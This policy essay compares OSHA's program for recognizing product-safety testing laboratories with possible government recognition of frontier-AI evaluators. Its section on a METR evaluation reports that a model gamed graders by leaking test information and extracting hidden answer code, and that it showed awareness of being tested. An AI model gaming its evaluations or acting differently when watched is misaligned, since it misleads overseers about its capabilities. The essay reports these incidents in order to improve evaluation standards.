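# OSHA's Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory program as a model for recognizing AI testers

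## What OSHA recognizes and why employers depend on it

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes and enforces federal rules on workplace safety. Some of those rules let employers use certain equipment, most of it electrical, only if an outside laboratory has tested it and found it safe. Private organizations do the testing. OSHA decides which of them are qualified, for which products and on what conditions, and designates each one a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL). The program's current legal basis dates from 1988.

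Companies that develop frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available) let outside organizations test some of those models. A government that wanted to rely on these tests would need a way to identify competent, independent testers. OSHA faced the same problem with power supplies and fire extinguishers in the early 1970s and took more than fifteen years to settle on a solution.

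### One power supply, from the factory to the inspector

Suppose a manufacturer has designed an industrial power supply, a metal box that turns mains electricity into the low-voltage direct current that factory controls run on. If the insulation inside fails, a worker who touches the casing may get a fatal shock. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory, where engineers check how hot the parts get and whether the insulation holds, among other things. They follow a test standard, a published document that sets the safety requirements for a type of product. OSHA generally relies on private standards organizations for these documents, as it noted in February 2026, rather than writing them itself.

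After testing, the laboratory certifies the product by stating that it meets the standard. The laboratory then authorizes the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on the product. On its program page, OSHA explains that the mark signifies that an NRTL tested and certified the product and that the product complies with the standard. Because the engineers tested only samples, while the mark goes on every unit produced, the laboratory also sends inspectors to the factory from time to time.

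Accreditation is an accreditation body's attestation that a laboratory or certifier meets a general competence standard, such as ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Recognition is OSHA's own decision that a named laboratory meets the criteria in federal regulations. Each recognition has a stated scope, which according to OSHA (2025) consists of the types of product the laboratory may test, each specified by a test standard, and the sites that have the technical capability to do the work. In its manual for running the program, *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), OSHA counts a laboratory as complying with the regulation if it meets the applicable parts of ISO/IEC 17025 and a companion standard for certifiers, along with OSHA's own added policies. But OSHA still makes the decision, and an accredited laboratory without a letter from OSHA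 is not an NRTL.

OSHA's vocabulary has changed. In 1988 it concluded that its rules called for third-party testing, not third-party certification, and it left the latter term out of its definition of an NRTL. OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999), an earlier edition of the manual, refers to product safety "certification" (by whatever term used). Older rules also use "listed," "labeled," "accepted" and "approved." For the power supply, all of these terms mean a favorable finding by a recognized laboratory.

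The employer is the last party involved. A factory owner buys the power supply and installs it. An OSHA inspector visiting the factory cannot repeat the laboratory's tests there, so she looks for the mark instead. If the mark is missing, or belongs to a laboratory that OSHA does not recognize for that type of product, she can cite the factory owner for a violation. OSHA told employers in a 2004 program page, *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs)*, that where its rules call for NRTL approval, it accepts only products approved by a laboratory on its list.

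### The employer's duty and its two exceptions

The duty comes from Subpart S of 29 CFR Part 1910, OSHA's electrical rules for general industry. When OSHA revised the subpart, it drew heavily on the National Electrical Code and a set of workplace electrical safety requirements, both from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body. Section 1910.303 makes electrical equipment acceptable only if it is "approved," and section 1910.399 defines the term. Equipment ordinarily qualifies the way the power supply did, when an NRTL accepts, certifies, lists or labels it, or otherwise determines it to be safe.

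Subpart S does not bind manufacturers, so when a factory plugs in an unmarked power supply, the factory breaks the rule and the company that sold it does not. When OSHA published the 1988 rule in the Federal Register (1988), the government's daily journal of rules and notices, it wrote that manufacturers, suppliers and vendors are "not directly subjected" to the testing requirements and are affected only through the agency's relationship with employers. Buyers who could face a citation therefore ask for the mark, and manufacturers who want the order pay a laboratory to test their products.

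Section 1910.399 has two other routes to approval, which OSHA in 1988 called minor exceptions. One covers equipment of a kind that no NRTL accepts, certifies, lists, labels or determines to be safe. Another federal agency, or a state or local authority that enforces the occupational safety provisions of the National Electrical Code, may inspect or test such equipment and find that it complies with the Code. NRTLs do certify industrial power supplies, so an employer cannot take one that failed a laboratory's tests, or never went through them, to the city's electrical inspector instead.

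The other exception is for custom-made equipment, which a manufacturer designs and builds for one customer. A power supply built to order for a single plant could qualify, but the same firm's catalogue model could not. The manufacturer itself may determine from test data that the equipment is safe for its intended use, and the employer must keep the data and show them to OSHA on request. This is the only case in the scheme where OSHA accepts a manufacturer's own determination that its product is safe.

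Under both the 1999 and the 2019 manuals, states that run their own workplace safety programs under OSHA's supervision may recognize laboratories themselves if their program is at least as effective as the federal one. They must also accept certifications from federally recognized laboratories where state and federal safety requirements match, and must tell the laboratories they recognize that the recognition applies only within the state.

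### Two names in the rulebook

Before 1988, OSHA's rules named two laboratories whose approval counted: Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which grew out of the fire insurance business, and Factory Mutual Research Corporation, the research arm of a group of industrial insurers. The agency eventually found 23 provisions that named them. Two gave the pair as examples of a nationally recognized laboratory, eight used their names to define "approved," and thirteen required one or both to approve a specific product, such as the hoisting machines on scaffolds or the fire extinguishers on vehicles that carry explosives.

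Even the least restrictive wording, "such as, but not limited to," did little to help a competitor of the laboratories named. The competitor had to show that it was the same sort of laboratory, and OSHA had no procedure for deciding whether it was. The agency wrote one in 1973, as Part 1907 of its regulations, but OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988), the abstract of the later rule, describes it as "unimplemented since its promulgation."

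MET, a competing laboratory in Baltimore, kept pursuing the matter. Leonard Frier, an electrician who became an engineer, had founded it in 1959. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) is the fullest account of MET's campaign. It favors MET throughout, but OSHA's preamble to the 1988 rule confirms the first two lawsuits. MET first applied for approval in May 1974. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, complained to OSHA about the closed market in 1976 and 1977 and received assurances. MET sued in 1982.

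OSHA settled the following year, agreeing to work toward a rule that would delete the two laboratories' names and create "a workable procedure" for designating others. In a January 1984 analysis quoted by the magazine, the agency conceded that its wording had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly," and that this might be a monopoly for some equipment, which only one of the two laboratories tested. OSHA published a proposal that March and held hearings in the autumn, but issued no rule for three years.

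MET went back to court in 1987. The government's lawyer argued that OSHA existed to protect workers and had more important things to do than look after "some competitive interest in the business community." That was a reasonable priority, but it didn't justify leaving in place a barrier that OSHA itself had created. Judge Joseph Young rejected the argument and in December ordered OSHA to complete the rulemaking within 120 days. OSHA published the rule on April 12, 1988, and it took effect on June 13.

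By then, hardly anyone defended the old wording. A UL representative had told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." Factory Mutual agreed that many other laboratories were qualified. Only a contractors' association objected to the change, saying that the existing laboratories had done well and that a change could confuse a public used to their labels. OSHA replied that it had seen no evidence that the change was likely to confuse people or reduce safety.

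### What replaced them

Replacing the names was harder than removing them. In 1984, OSHA had proposed to recognize private accreditation bodies, which would then accredit the laboratories. It now dropped that plan in the Federal Register as cumbersome. It had also considered letting laboratories designate themselves by certifying that they met a published definition. Commenters feared that incompetent laboratories would take advantage of this. Employers would not know whether OSHA would accept what they had bought, and an inspector in the field could hardly judge a laboratory that might be "many miles or continents away."

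So OSHA took on the job of recognizing laboratories itself. Many participants opposed this, and the agency promised to look for alternatives to its own involvement. Factory Mutual, however, urged the federal government to keep the responsibility until private accreditation bodies had shown they could handle it. Almost four decades later, OSHA still decides each application.

The agency put its definition of an NRTL in a new section, 1910.7. The four criteria in paragraph (b) have kept their wording since, as the government's online code of regulations shows in the eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*. A laboratory must meet all of them:

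1. It has the equipment, trained staff, written procedures and quality controls to test each product it approves against an appropriate standard.
2. As far as the product requires, it controls the use of its mark, inspects production at the factory and checks marked products in the field.
3. It is "completely independent" of the employers who must use tested equipment and of the companies that make or sell what it tests, a phrase that OSHA has read less literally since 2019.
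4. It has effective procedures for producing objective findings and for handling complaints and disputes fairly.

A laboratory can be recognized for just one type of product. OSHA wrote that one NRTL could test only ground fault circuit interrupters, which cut off the power when current leaks, and another only safety cans for fuel. This made entry much easier for small firms, because they could build competence in one type of product and apply to add others later.

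MET was the first laboratory to apply, in April 1988, and OSHA recognized it on May 16, 1989 (OSHA, 2002). OSHA had already recognized UL and Factory Mutual temporarily, for five years from June 13, 1988, without an initial application (OSHA, 1995). It did so because employers would for a time have had no way to comply with some of its standards if the two dominant laboratories had lost their standing on the day the rule took effect.

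The stopgap then led to a new complaint. By the magazine's account, MET could certify only from its Baltimore site and only to a few dozen standards, and it needed OSHA's permission to add more, while UL could use whatever standards it liked and open offices abroad at will. When the five years ran out, OSHA let the temporary status continue until it had ruled on the two laboratories' applications. MET sued a third time in January 1994. UL joined the case and argued that OSHA had authority only to make workplaces safe, not to correct unfairness between competitors. MET answered that an agency must correct unfairness it has created. Judge Young sided with MET, noting that UL and Factory Mutual escaped the on-site reviews required of every other NRTL. In February 1995 he ordered OSHA to finish its review of the two without delay. Both later received regular recognition.

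UL kept most of the market after it opened to other laboratories. The magazine reported in 1995 that more than ten laboratories had become NRTLs and that customers were getting lower prices and faster service, but it put UL's share of certifications for electrical appliances and similar equipment at 80 percent or more. The number of laboratories had grown to more than 15 by the time of a 2017 reprint of the article. ISO 45001 Expert, a consultant's blog, gave a secondhand count of 21 in the spring of 2026, which it attributed to OSHA's records.

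### What recognition does not confer

OSHA attaches the same disclaimer to its notices about individual laboratories. In May 2026, it wrote that recognition is "not a delegation or grant of government authority" (OSHA, 2026). In an April 2025 notice, OSHA described recognition as an acknowledgment that the laboratory can test and certify the products within its scope, and added that employers may meet its standards by using products with that certification (OSHA, 2025).

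The 1988 debate over recalls illustrates this. OSHA had proposed that laboratories make provision for recall when a hazardous product turned up in use. UL objected that it had no delegated authority to order recalls. OSHA agreed, said it had never meant to give anyone that power, and removed the wording. If our power supply turns out to be dangerous, the laboratory can act under its contract with the manufacturer, for instance by withdrawing permission to use the mark, but it cannot order a recall or fine the factory that installed the units.

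Still, the laboratory's opinion matters more than the disclaimer suggests. Outside the two exceptions, the factory owner cannot lawfully use the power supply without a favorable finding from some NRTL. OSHA keeps the power to penalize employers, but the laboratories decide, product by product, what employers can buy without risking a penalty. OSHA therefore has good reason to be selective about which laboratories it recognizes.

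### Who tests frontier models

A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind makes a frontier model by training a very large neural network, mostly on text, images and computer code, and then refining its behavior. The model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a program or, with access to software tools, work through a long task without supervision. Developers test their own models, and outside organizations called AI evaluators also test a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards, in some cases before release. Evaluators give the model sets of tasks and report, for example, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or whether it refuses dangerous requests even when a skilled user tries to get around the refusal.

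METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, focuses on how much AI models can do on their own. It gives them software and research tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests for deception. Its researchers build situations in which a model could complete its assignment more easily by misleading the people supervising it, and record how often it does.

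Governments have their own AI testers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. Both test models with public staff and money, and both began testing under voluntary agreements with developers. They can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, some of it classified, that a private evaluator would not normally have access to.

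Neither body does quite what OSHA does, since OSHA assesses laboratories and the laboratories test the power supplies. METR and Apollo Research look more like the laboratories, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and they report findings rather than issue a mark certifying that a model meets a published standard. An American company that uses a frontier model in its offices also has no duty to choose one that a recognized tester has approved, as the factory owner does under section 1910.303.

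## The safety standards a laboratory tests against

An NRTL may certify products only to the test standards in its scope, as OSHA explained in an older FAQ. This makes OSHA's job manageable, because the agency only has to decide whether a laboratory can carry out the tests that a particular published standard requires, not whether it is competent in general.

An agency that set out to recognize METR would start from a different position, because METR designs its own tests.

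### What counts as a test standard

Paragraph (c) of section 1910.7, as the eCFR gives it, sets three conditions for OSHA to treat a test standard as "appropriate":

1. It has recognition in the United States as a safety standard that provides an adequate level of safety.
2. It is compatible with national codes and installation standards, and stays current as those change.
3. A standards development organization wrote it, using a method that takes in the views of industry, experts, users, consumers and government.

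A document doesn't have to meet any of the three requirements if the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the US, has designated it a product safety standard. Test standards from ASTM International, another standards body, are also exempt if laboratories use them to evaluate products or materials.

In its 2019 manual, OSHA added practical conditions for a test standard. A laboratory must be able to determine, by testing or inspection, that a specific product meets the standard's safety requirements. The standard must also cover products that OSHA's rules require an NRTL to certify. OSHA accidentally left out another condition. *Revisions to Policy Impacting Appropriate Test Standards at Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (Sweatt, 2020) restored the requirement that a test standard be consistent with ISO/IEC 17007, international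 guidance on how to write requirements that someone can check a product against.

Paragraph (d) lets a laboratory ask to use some other standard. Before the laboratory uses it, the Assistant Secretary of Labor who heads OSHA must determine that it provides an adequate level of safety. Paragraph (d) doesn't require the broad consultation that paragraph (c) does, so in principle a laboratory could propose a standard it had written itself. There is little public evidence of how this works in practice. A May 2025 copy of OSHA's online index lists only one Federal Register notice under the paragraph, in which OSHA (2014) revised its general policy on adding new standards.

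OSHA's procedures leave little room for a laboratory that measures how a product behaves without any published standard, although the wording of paragraph (b)(1)(ii) looks even more open. The paragraph covers laboratories capable of "experimental testing" to determine whether equipment conforms to a test standard or achieves "performance in a specified manner." Read alone, the last phrase could include such a laboratory. But applicants must list the standards they want, and under the 2019 manual an application is inadequate unless OSHA can approve at least one of them. If a standard doesn't specify a test method, the applicant must identify the one it will use, and OSHA can ask for documentation that it works.

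### How standards enter and leave the list

OSHA keeps a list of the standards it has found appropriate. It may add a standard after a laboratory applies to use it, or after learning of it from a standards organization or another agency. In the second case, OSHA publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, takes comments and then announces its decision. One reason OSHA (2019) gave for adding a standard is that it covers a type of product that no standard covered before. In August 2024, OSHA (2024) added UL 3741, on controlling hazards in solar power systems, in the same notice in which it recognized UL to test to it.

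OSHA more often deletes standards in bulk. Its *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (September 13, 2023) removed 26 standards, including those for household refrigerators, dehumidifiers, electric chain saws and hair clippers. The organizations that published them had withdrawn 22 without naming a replacement. They had amended the other four, three of which were versions of one standard for medical electrical equipment, so OSHA added two current documents in their place. It then removed the deleted standards from the scopes of 15 recognized laboratories. FM Approvals, the successor to Factory Mutual's laboratory, lost two standards and UL lost 21.

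When a new standard replaces an old one, OSHA compares the two before adding the new one to a laboratory's scope. If the new standard is substantially identical and requires no additional or different technical capability, OSHA can add it directly. Otherwise, the laboratory must show that it can do the new work, either in a full application or in a shorter procedure in which OSHA sends a table of the differences and asks for evidence on those points alone.

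In the same notice, OSHA gave other grounds for removing a document, including one that is important for AI. A document that describes how to perform a single test is a test method, which OSHA doesn't accept as a test standard. For example, a method for measuring the temperature of a power supply's casing produces a number, but a standard has to state how hot the casing may get. A laboratory may use the method, but OSHA will not recognize the laboratory for the method alone. OSHA repeated this policy in February 2026 in *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026), which deleted 16 more withdrawn standards, most of them for equipment used in explosive atmospheres.

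Nobody commented on either proposal. Even so, the 2023 changes took two months from proposal to final notice, and the later ones took almost five.

A recognized laboratory can change a standard's test methods or pass-fail criteria more quickly. It must notify OSHA, certify that the revised version is at least as effective, and supply the data behind that conclusion. It need not report minor deviations, such as using a more accurate instrument. If OSHA decides that the revision does not provide a substantially equivalent level of safety, it ends that part of the laboratory's recognition, and the laboratory must tell the affected manufacturers.

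### Repeatable tests and unfamiliar products

A standard may specify what a product must withstand but not exactly how to test it. The laboratory then writes a procedure, and OSHA's manual lists what it should cover, including the equipment and its accuracy, the surrounding conditions, the data to record, and how to prepare the samples. OSHA lets a laboratory use a procedure only if it has "objective acceptance criteria that assure reasonable repeatability of tests," so two engineers who test the same power supply on different days should reach the same conclusion.

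Products change faster than standards, and a manufacturer might build a power supply around a component that the standard's writers never considered. When a standard does not apply in part or in whole, the manual tells laboratories to have a procedure for handling "newly developed or unique technologies" using test standards for which they already hold recognition. Engineers can borrow a suitable requirement from a related standard in the laboratory's scope, but they must give a reason for any section they skip and record how they interpreted the rest. This works only if the existing standards contain enough requirements to adapt.

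### UL as author and as laboratory

UL publishes many of the standards on OSHA's list, including 18 of the 26 that the agency deleted in September 2023. UL also tests products against its own standards, competing with other laboratories that use them. Eurofins, which now owns MET, tells customers in *NRTL Standards* that the need for UL's approval is a common misconception. OSHA recognizes Eurofins for more than 200 product standard categories, many of them for standards written by UL.

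Still, a laboratory that writes a standard has a head start in getting recognized to test against it. UL 3741 was new to the program when OSHA recognized UL for it, so no other NRTL could have had the standard in its scope before then.

UL has since divided its work among three organizations. UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit, publishes the standards. UL Research Institutes, also a nonprofit, does safety research. UL Solutions, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, does the testing and certification. The separation is only partial, because UL Standards & Engagement kept control of UL Solutions when the company went public in 2024, and UL Solutions still helps to develop the standards. UL Solutions also writes its own criteria for new technologies, including AI.

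### What exists for AI

UL Solutions (2025) launched an AI safety certification service in November 2025, based on UL 3115. This is an "outline of investigation," a set of criteria that the company writes when no UL standard exists for a technology. UL 3115 covers AI-based products, such as devices that learn from use and update themselves wirelessly, and addresses their reliability, security, privacy and fairness, among other things. A product either passes or fails, and one that passes can carry the UL mark.

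That decision is based on records customers send in of how they built their systems. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that it was delivering the service "entirely through document review." Later in the same interview he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions," which seems to contradict the first statement unless he was describing how the service is meant to work eventually. He said the result applies only to one version and one use at one point in time. He expected that something like UL 3115 might become a UL standard, and noted that an outline is quicker to update in the meantime.

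UL 3115 would probably not qualify under paragraph (c) as it stands, because it was written by a testing company rather than by a standards organization using a consultative process. A laboratory could propose it under paragraph (d), but OSHA would first need a rule requiring certification of the products the standard covers.

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, announced in July 2026, tests models on data that developers have not seen. Test questions often leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will start with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and the analysis of public safety video. Participation is voluntary, and developers learn how their models compare with others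 on identical tasks. NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring, which are much of what a test method needs. However, a comparative ranking doesn't establish what score is safe, and NIST says that publishing a result is not government approval.

UL's research arm, UL Research Institutes, also has an AI assessment group, the Digital Safety Research Institute. The group joined an earlier NIST consortium on AI safety, which it announced in *Digital Safety Research Institute Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*.

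The international and European standards bodies also have committees on AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint international committee, produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's processes, so a company could earn one whatever its model scored on a test of hacking ability. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee, has been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, chiefly its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A frontier model would fall under the act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

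### One model, three results

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a network or carry out AI research without people in control. To turn such a test into a standard of the kind OSHA recognizes, the standard's writers would have to specify at least five things, each of which has a counterpart in the power supply test.

| What the standard fixes | Power supply | Dangerous-capability test |
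|---|---|---|
| Version | Samples that match the units the factory makes | A named version of the model, with or without its safeguards |
| Tools | Measuring instruments and their accuracy | The software through which the model runs commands and sees the results |
| Effort | Voltage, load and temperature during the test | Prompts, number of attempts, and the time and computing power allowed |
| Scoring | Which readings count | What counts as success, including when the model cheats |
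| Threshold | The highest temperature allowed | The level of capability at which the model fails |

An evaluator can always put more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with a better prompt or on the tenth attempt, so an evaluator who stops early will report weaker capabilities than one who keeps going.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a test result can depend on scoring alone. METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon on a suite of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human by estimate, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

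The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

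If a standard had set the limit at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under the other two, on the same test runs. The standard would therefore have to specify the scoring rule. It would also have to specify whether only the best estimate or the whole confidence interval must fall below the limit, because the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours.

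Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a person in bare feet and over 3,000 in boots. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure is defensible, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But finding a way around the grader also takes skill, and on a test of hacking ability that may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure. A standard would need a rule for scoring cheating, and the right rule may depend on the danger being tested for.

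METR judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. The judgment may well be right, and an experienced evaluator's opinion is useful, but a second evaluator could not repeat it the way an engineer repeats an insulation test.

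OpenAI also set the threshold. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below "High" in self-improvement, all under OpenAI's own definitions. The equivalent for the power supply would be letting its manufacturer decide how hot the casing may get.

Unlike electrical equipment, an AI model may also be able to recognize that it is being tested. METR observed that the model had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in use, and a perfectly repeatable test would then give the same misleading result every time.

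### Recognizing testers before standards exist

One reasonable conclusion is that recognition has to wait until standards exist. OSHA can assess a laboratory because it can check the laboratory's work against a standard. Without one, an agency would have to take an evaluator's word for what counts as a good test. Two recognized evaluators could reach opposite results on the same model, as METR's three figures show, and developers would have an incentive to hire the one with the more lenient scoring rule. OSHA also does not recognize laboratories for test methods, and most dangerous-capability tests look much more like methods than standards.

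Waiting has drawbacks, however. Developers are releasing models now, and governments that want outside test results need some way to judge evaluators. Standards organizations may take years to agree on a threshold for, say, help with a cyberattack, and by then the tests may no longer work on the newest models.

An agency could instead recognize an evaluator for a method. The evaluator would submit a written procedure covering the version, tools, effort and scoring, with evidence that other people get similar results when they run it. It would then report what it measured and leave the pass-fail decision to whoever had authority to make it. Several parts of OSHA's rule would be useful here. The phrase "performance in a specified manner" fairly describes what such an evaluator would measure, and paragraph (d) gives an agency a way to approve a document that no standards body has adopted. OSHA's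 notification procedure would let evaluators improve a method without waiting months for each revision, provided they sent in the supporting data.

The agency could also recognize an evaluator for a whole risk area, such as cyberattacks, and let the evaluator's staff choose the methods. This would adapt better to new models, but it would give the agency much less to check. If an evaluator had picked the 71-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agency could object to its judgment but could not point to a rule it had broken. It seems better to start by recognizing evaluators for specific methods, and to add a risk area only where the evaluator has to publish its scoring rules before it tests.

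Either approach would need a new law, since OSHA's program covers only products that its own rules require laboratories to certify. Recognition for a method would also confer less than NRTL status does, because the evaluator could say only that it had measured the model competently, not that the model met a safety standard. The law should bar the evaluator and the developer from advertising the result as approval.

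## How a laboratory applies and how OSHA judges its competence

A new laboratory that wants to certify industrial power supplies must establish "by a preponderance of the evidence" that it is entitled to recognition, according to the regulation in the eCFR. This means it has to show that it probably meets the criteria, and OSHA can turn it down without proving that it is incompetent.

### From the application to the letter

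In its 2019 manual, OSHA asks an applying laboratory for an organizational chart, three forms, the sites and test standards the laboratory wants in its scope, and all its written policies and procedures, in English. The laboratory must add a table showing where those documents cover each requirement it has to meet. For any equipment a test standard requires, the laboratory gives an example of the instrument it would use, including the model and identification numbers. It also submits its application fees with these materials.

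OSHA first checks only that the application is complete. If something is missing, the laboratory has 30 days to supply it, and after that it must apply again. OSHA then reviews the documents in detail and lists any "non-conformances," meaning failures to meet a requirement. The laboratory usually has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't, OSHA treats the application as withdrawn. If its response leaves problems unresolved, OSHA moves toward refusing the application without visiting the laboratory.

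Otherwise, two or more OSHA staff visit, typically for two to three days. The regulation also lets OSHA send outside contractors with the right expertise. Before the visit, the laboratory must give OSHA a complete list of its project files from a period that OSHA chooses. The assessors pick which files to read, which makes it hard for a laboratory to show them only its best work. They tour the test areas, go through the laboratory's procedures with its staff, and normally deliver a written report of findings at a closing meeting.

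The laboratory has 90 days to answer the report. For each non-conformance, it must identify the root cause, correct the problem and send evidence of the correction. If an engineer had used a voltmeter whose calibration had lapsed, for example, the laboratory would have to recalibrate the meter, find out why nobody noticed the lapse and change its procedures accordingly. OSHA can extend the deadline, in some cases to six months.

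OSHA's staff then recommend approval or send the laboratory a negative finding, which gives it 30 days to respond. The laboratory can revise its application, but only once and for an extra fee, or ask OSHA to send the original to the Assistant Secretary with a statement of why the laboratory deserves approval.

The Assistant Secretary makes a preliminary finding, which OSHA publishes in the Federal Register. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and OSHA can hold an informal hearing if the comments raise an issue it needs to resolve. The preliminary finding gives the laboratory no temporary status. Recognition begins on the day OSHA publishes the final decision and lasts five years. A recognized laboratory receives a letter that states the scope of its recognition and any conditions. A laboratory that is denied recognition has no further appeal within the Department of Labor.

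Adding a test standard later is easier. The comment period can be as short as 15 days, and OSHA generally skips the visit unless the work is new to the laboratory or the agency has concerns about it.

OSHA also sends a foreign laboratory's application to the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, who considers whether the laboratory's home country gives American laboratories the same chance to apply for approval there. OSHA must take the answer into account, so a government's trade policy could hurt a competent laboratory's application.

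### What the assessors look for

OSHA's *Japan Electrical Safety & Environment Technology Laboratories* (2025) shows how the agency judges capability, the first of the regulation's four criteria. The laboratory, known as JET, wanted to certify inverters and similar equipment for independent power systems under one test standard, UL 1741.

OSHA examined JET's test areas and energy sources, its equipment list, and its procedures for testing and for capturing the data that UL 1741 requires. It judged the staff on their education, training, technical knowledge and experience. It also checked that JET audits itself and follows up on the problems it finds. The assessors found non-conformances in three of the four areas that the regulation covers, all except independence, and JET corrected them to OSHA's satisfaction. The notice doesn't describe the non-conformances, though other applicants could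 have learned from them.

OSHA is especially strict about calibration, because a voltmeter that reads low can make a dangerous power supply look safe. An accredited laboratory must normally calibrate the test equipment, and a calibration laboratory within the applicant's own organization needs accreditation too. OSHA makes exceptions for simple tools such as rulers and for equipment that no accredited laboratory calibrates. For such equipment, the applicant may use the manufacturer or an unaccredited laboratory that the applicant has vetted.

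Application guidelines from OSHA (2000), which the agency cancelled in 2019, required evidence that would also be useful for judging AI testers. Applicants had to submit résumés of key staff and samples of their test data sheets. They also had to state how many products they had already evaluated under each test standard at each site.

Educated Design and Development (ED&D) applied in October 1996, and OSHA closed its application in May 2003. *OSHA Correctly Denied ED&D's Incomplete NRTL Application* (2005), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, reports that the company could not show it was ready to certify products. ED&D had sent only a drawing of its proposed certification mark, which it had not registered. OSHA pointed out in 1997 that ED&D had no procedures for inspecting factories, and the company still had none when assessors visited in March 2000.

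The assessor also found that ED&D's internal audit checklists were nearly useless. They had the auditor confirm that someone was responsible for a policy but not check whether anyone followed it, and they didn't require him to record which documents he had examined. OSHA asked for a revised checklist but never received one.

None of this proves that ED&D's engineers were bad at testing. OSHA mostly assesses whether a laboratory has a system that would catch its engineers' mistakes, and its visits are too short to establish much more. This is probably good enough for electrical testing, because the test standard specifies what the engineers should do.

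### An old edition of the ISO standard

Under its 2019 manual, OSHA assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025:2005 and, for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065:2012. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17025 had come out in 2017, but OSHA requires laboratories to use the 2005 edition and disregard the usual rule that the latest edition applies.

Slow drafting probably explains the mismatch. OSHA reported in 2015 that it had a draft aligned with the two ISO standards and planned to issue it in fiscal year 2017, but the manual did not take effect until October 2019. OSHA was still applying it in April 2025, when it published its preliminary finding on JET, although the manual allows the agency to issue guidance on newer editions of the standards.

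For electrical laboratories this is mostly a nuisance, since the principles of good calibration have not changed much since 2005. An AI agency could not rely on a manual fourteen years out of date. It could avoid the problem by putting general requirements, such as keeping records and correcting errors, in the regulation, and anything about how to test a model in a document it can revise within weeks.

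### What it costs

OSHA charges laboratories for its work. The regulation gives the formula:

Activity fee = (hours to complete the activity × staff cost per hour) + travel costs

OSHA may use either average or actual figures. Say that two assessors each spend three eight-hour days at a laboratory, which comes to 48 hours. If their time cost $100 an hour and their travel $6,000, the visit would cost the laboratory $10,800. (The rates are invented, but the length of the visit matches an assumption OSHA used when it set its fees in 2011.)

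Under that 2011 schedule, OSHA charged $17,750 to review a first application, according to *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Reviewing an application to add sites cost $8,280, and most other expansions and renewals cost $300. Visits and other stages had separate fees.

OSHA expected the new fees to cover about 95 percent of the program's costs once it had phased them in. Fees covered far less in fiscal year 2012, when OSHA estimated revenue of about $100,000 and spending of $870,000. Laboratories also pay for audits after recognition, but OSHA's staff had been too busy to carry out many of them. OSHA's paperwork estimate, *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2017), put the expenses that laboratories reimburse at $348,192 a year.

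### How long it takes

Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, applied in February 1998 and won recognition 27 months later, in May 2000, which turned out to be fairly quick. (OSHA later proposed to deny its renewal but then granted it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *OSHA Grants Curtis-Straus Renewal of Recognition*.) GAO examined all 13 applications that OSHA approved between June 2007 and June 2012 and found that the agency had missed its own time target for every one.

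| Application | OSHA's target | Actual time | Number approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recognition | 12 to 18 months | 2.6 years and 5 years | 2 |
| Expansion | 6 to 8 months | 1.2 to 3.2 years | 10 |
| Renewal | 3 to 4 months | 4.4 years | 1 |

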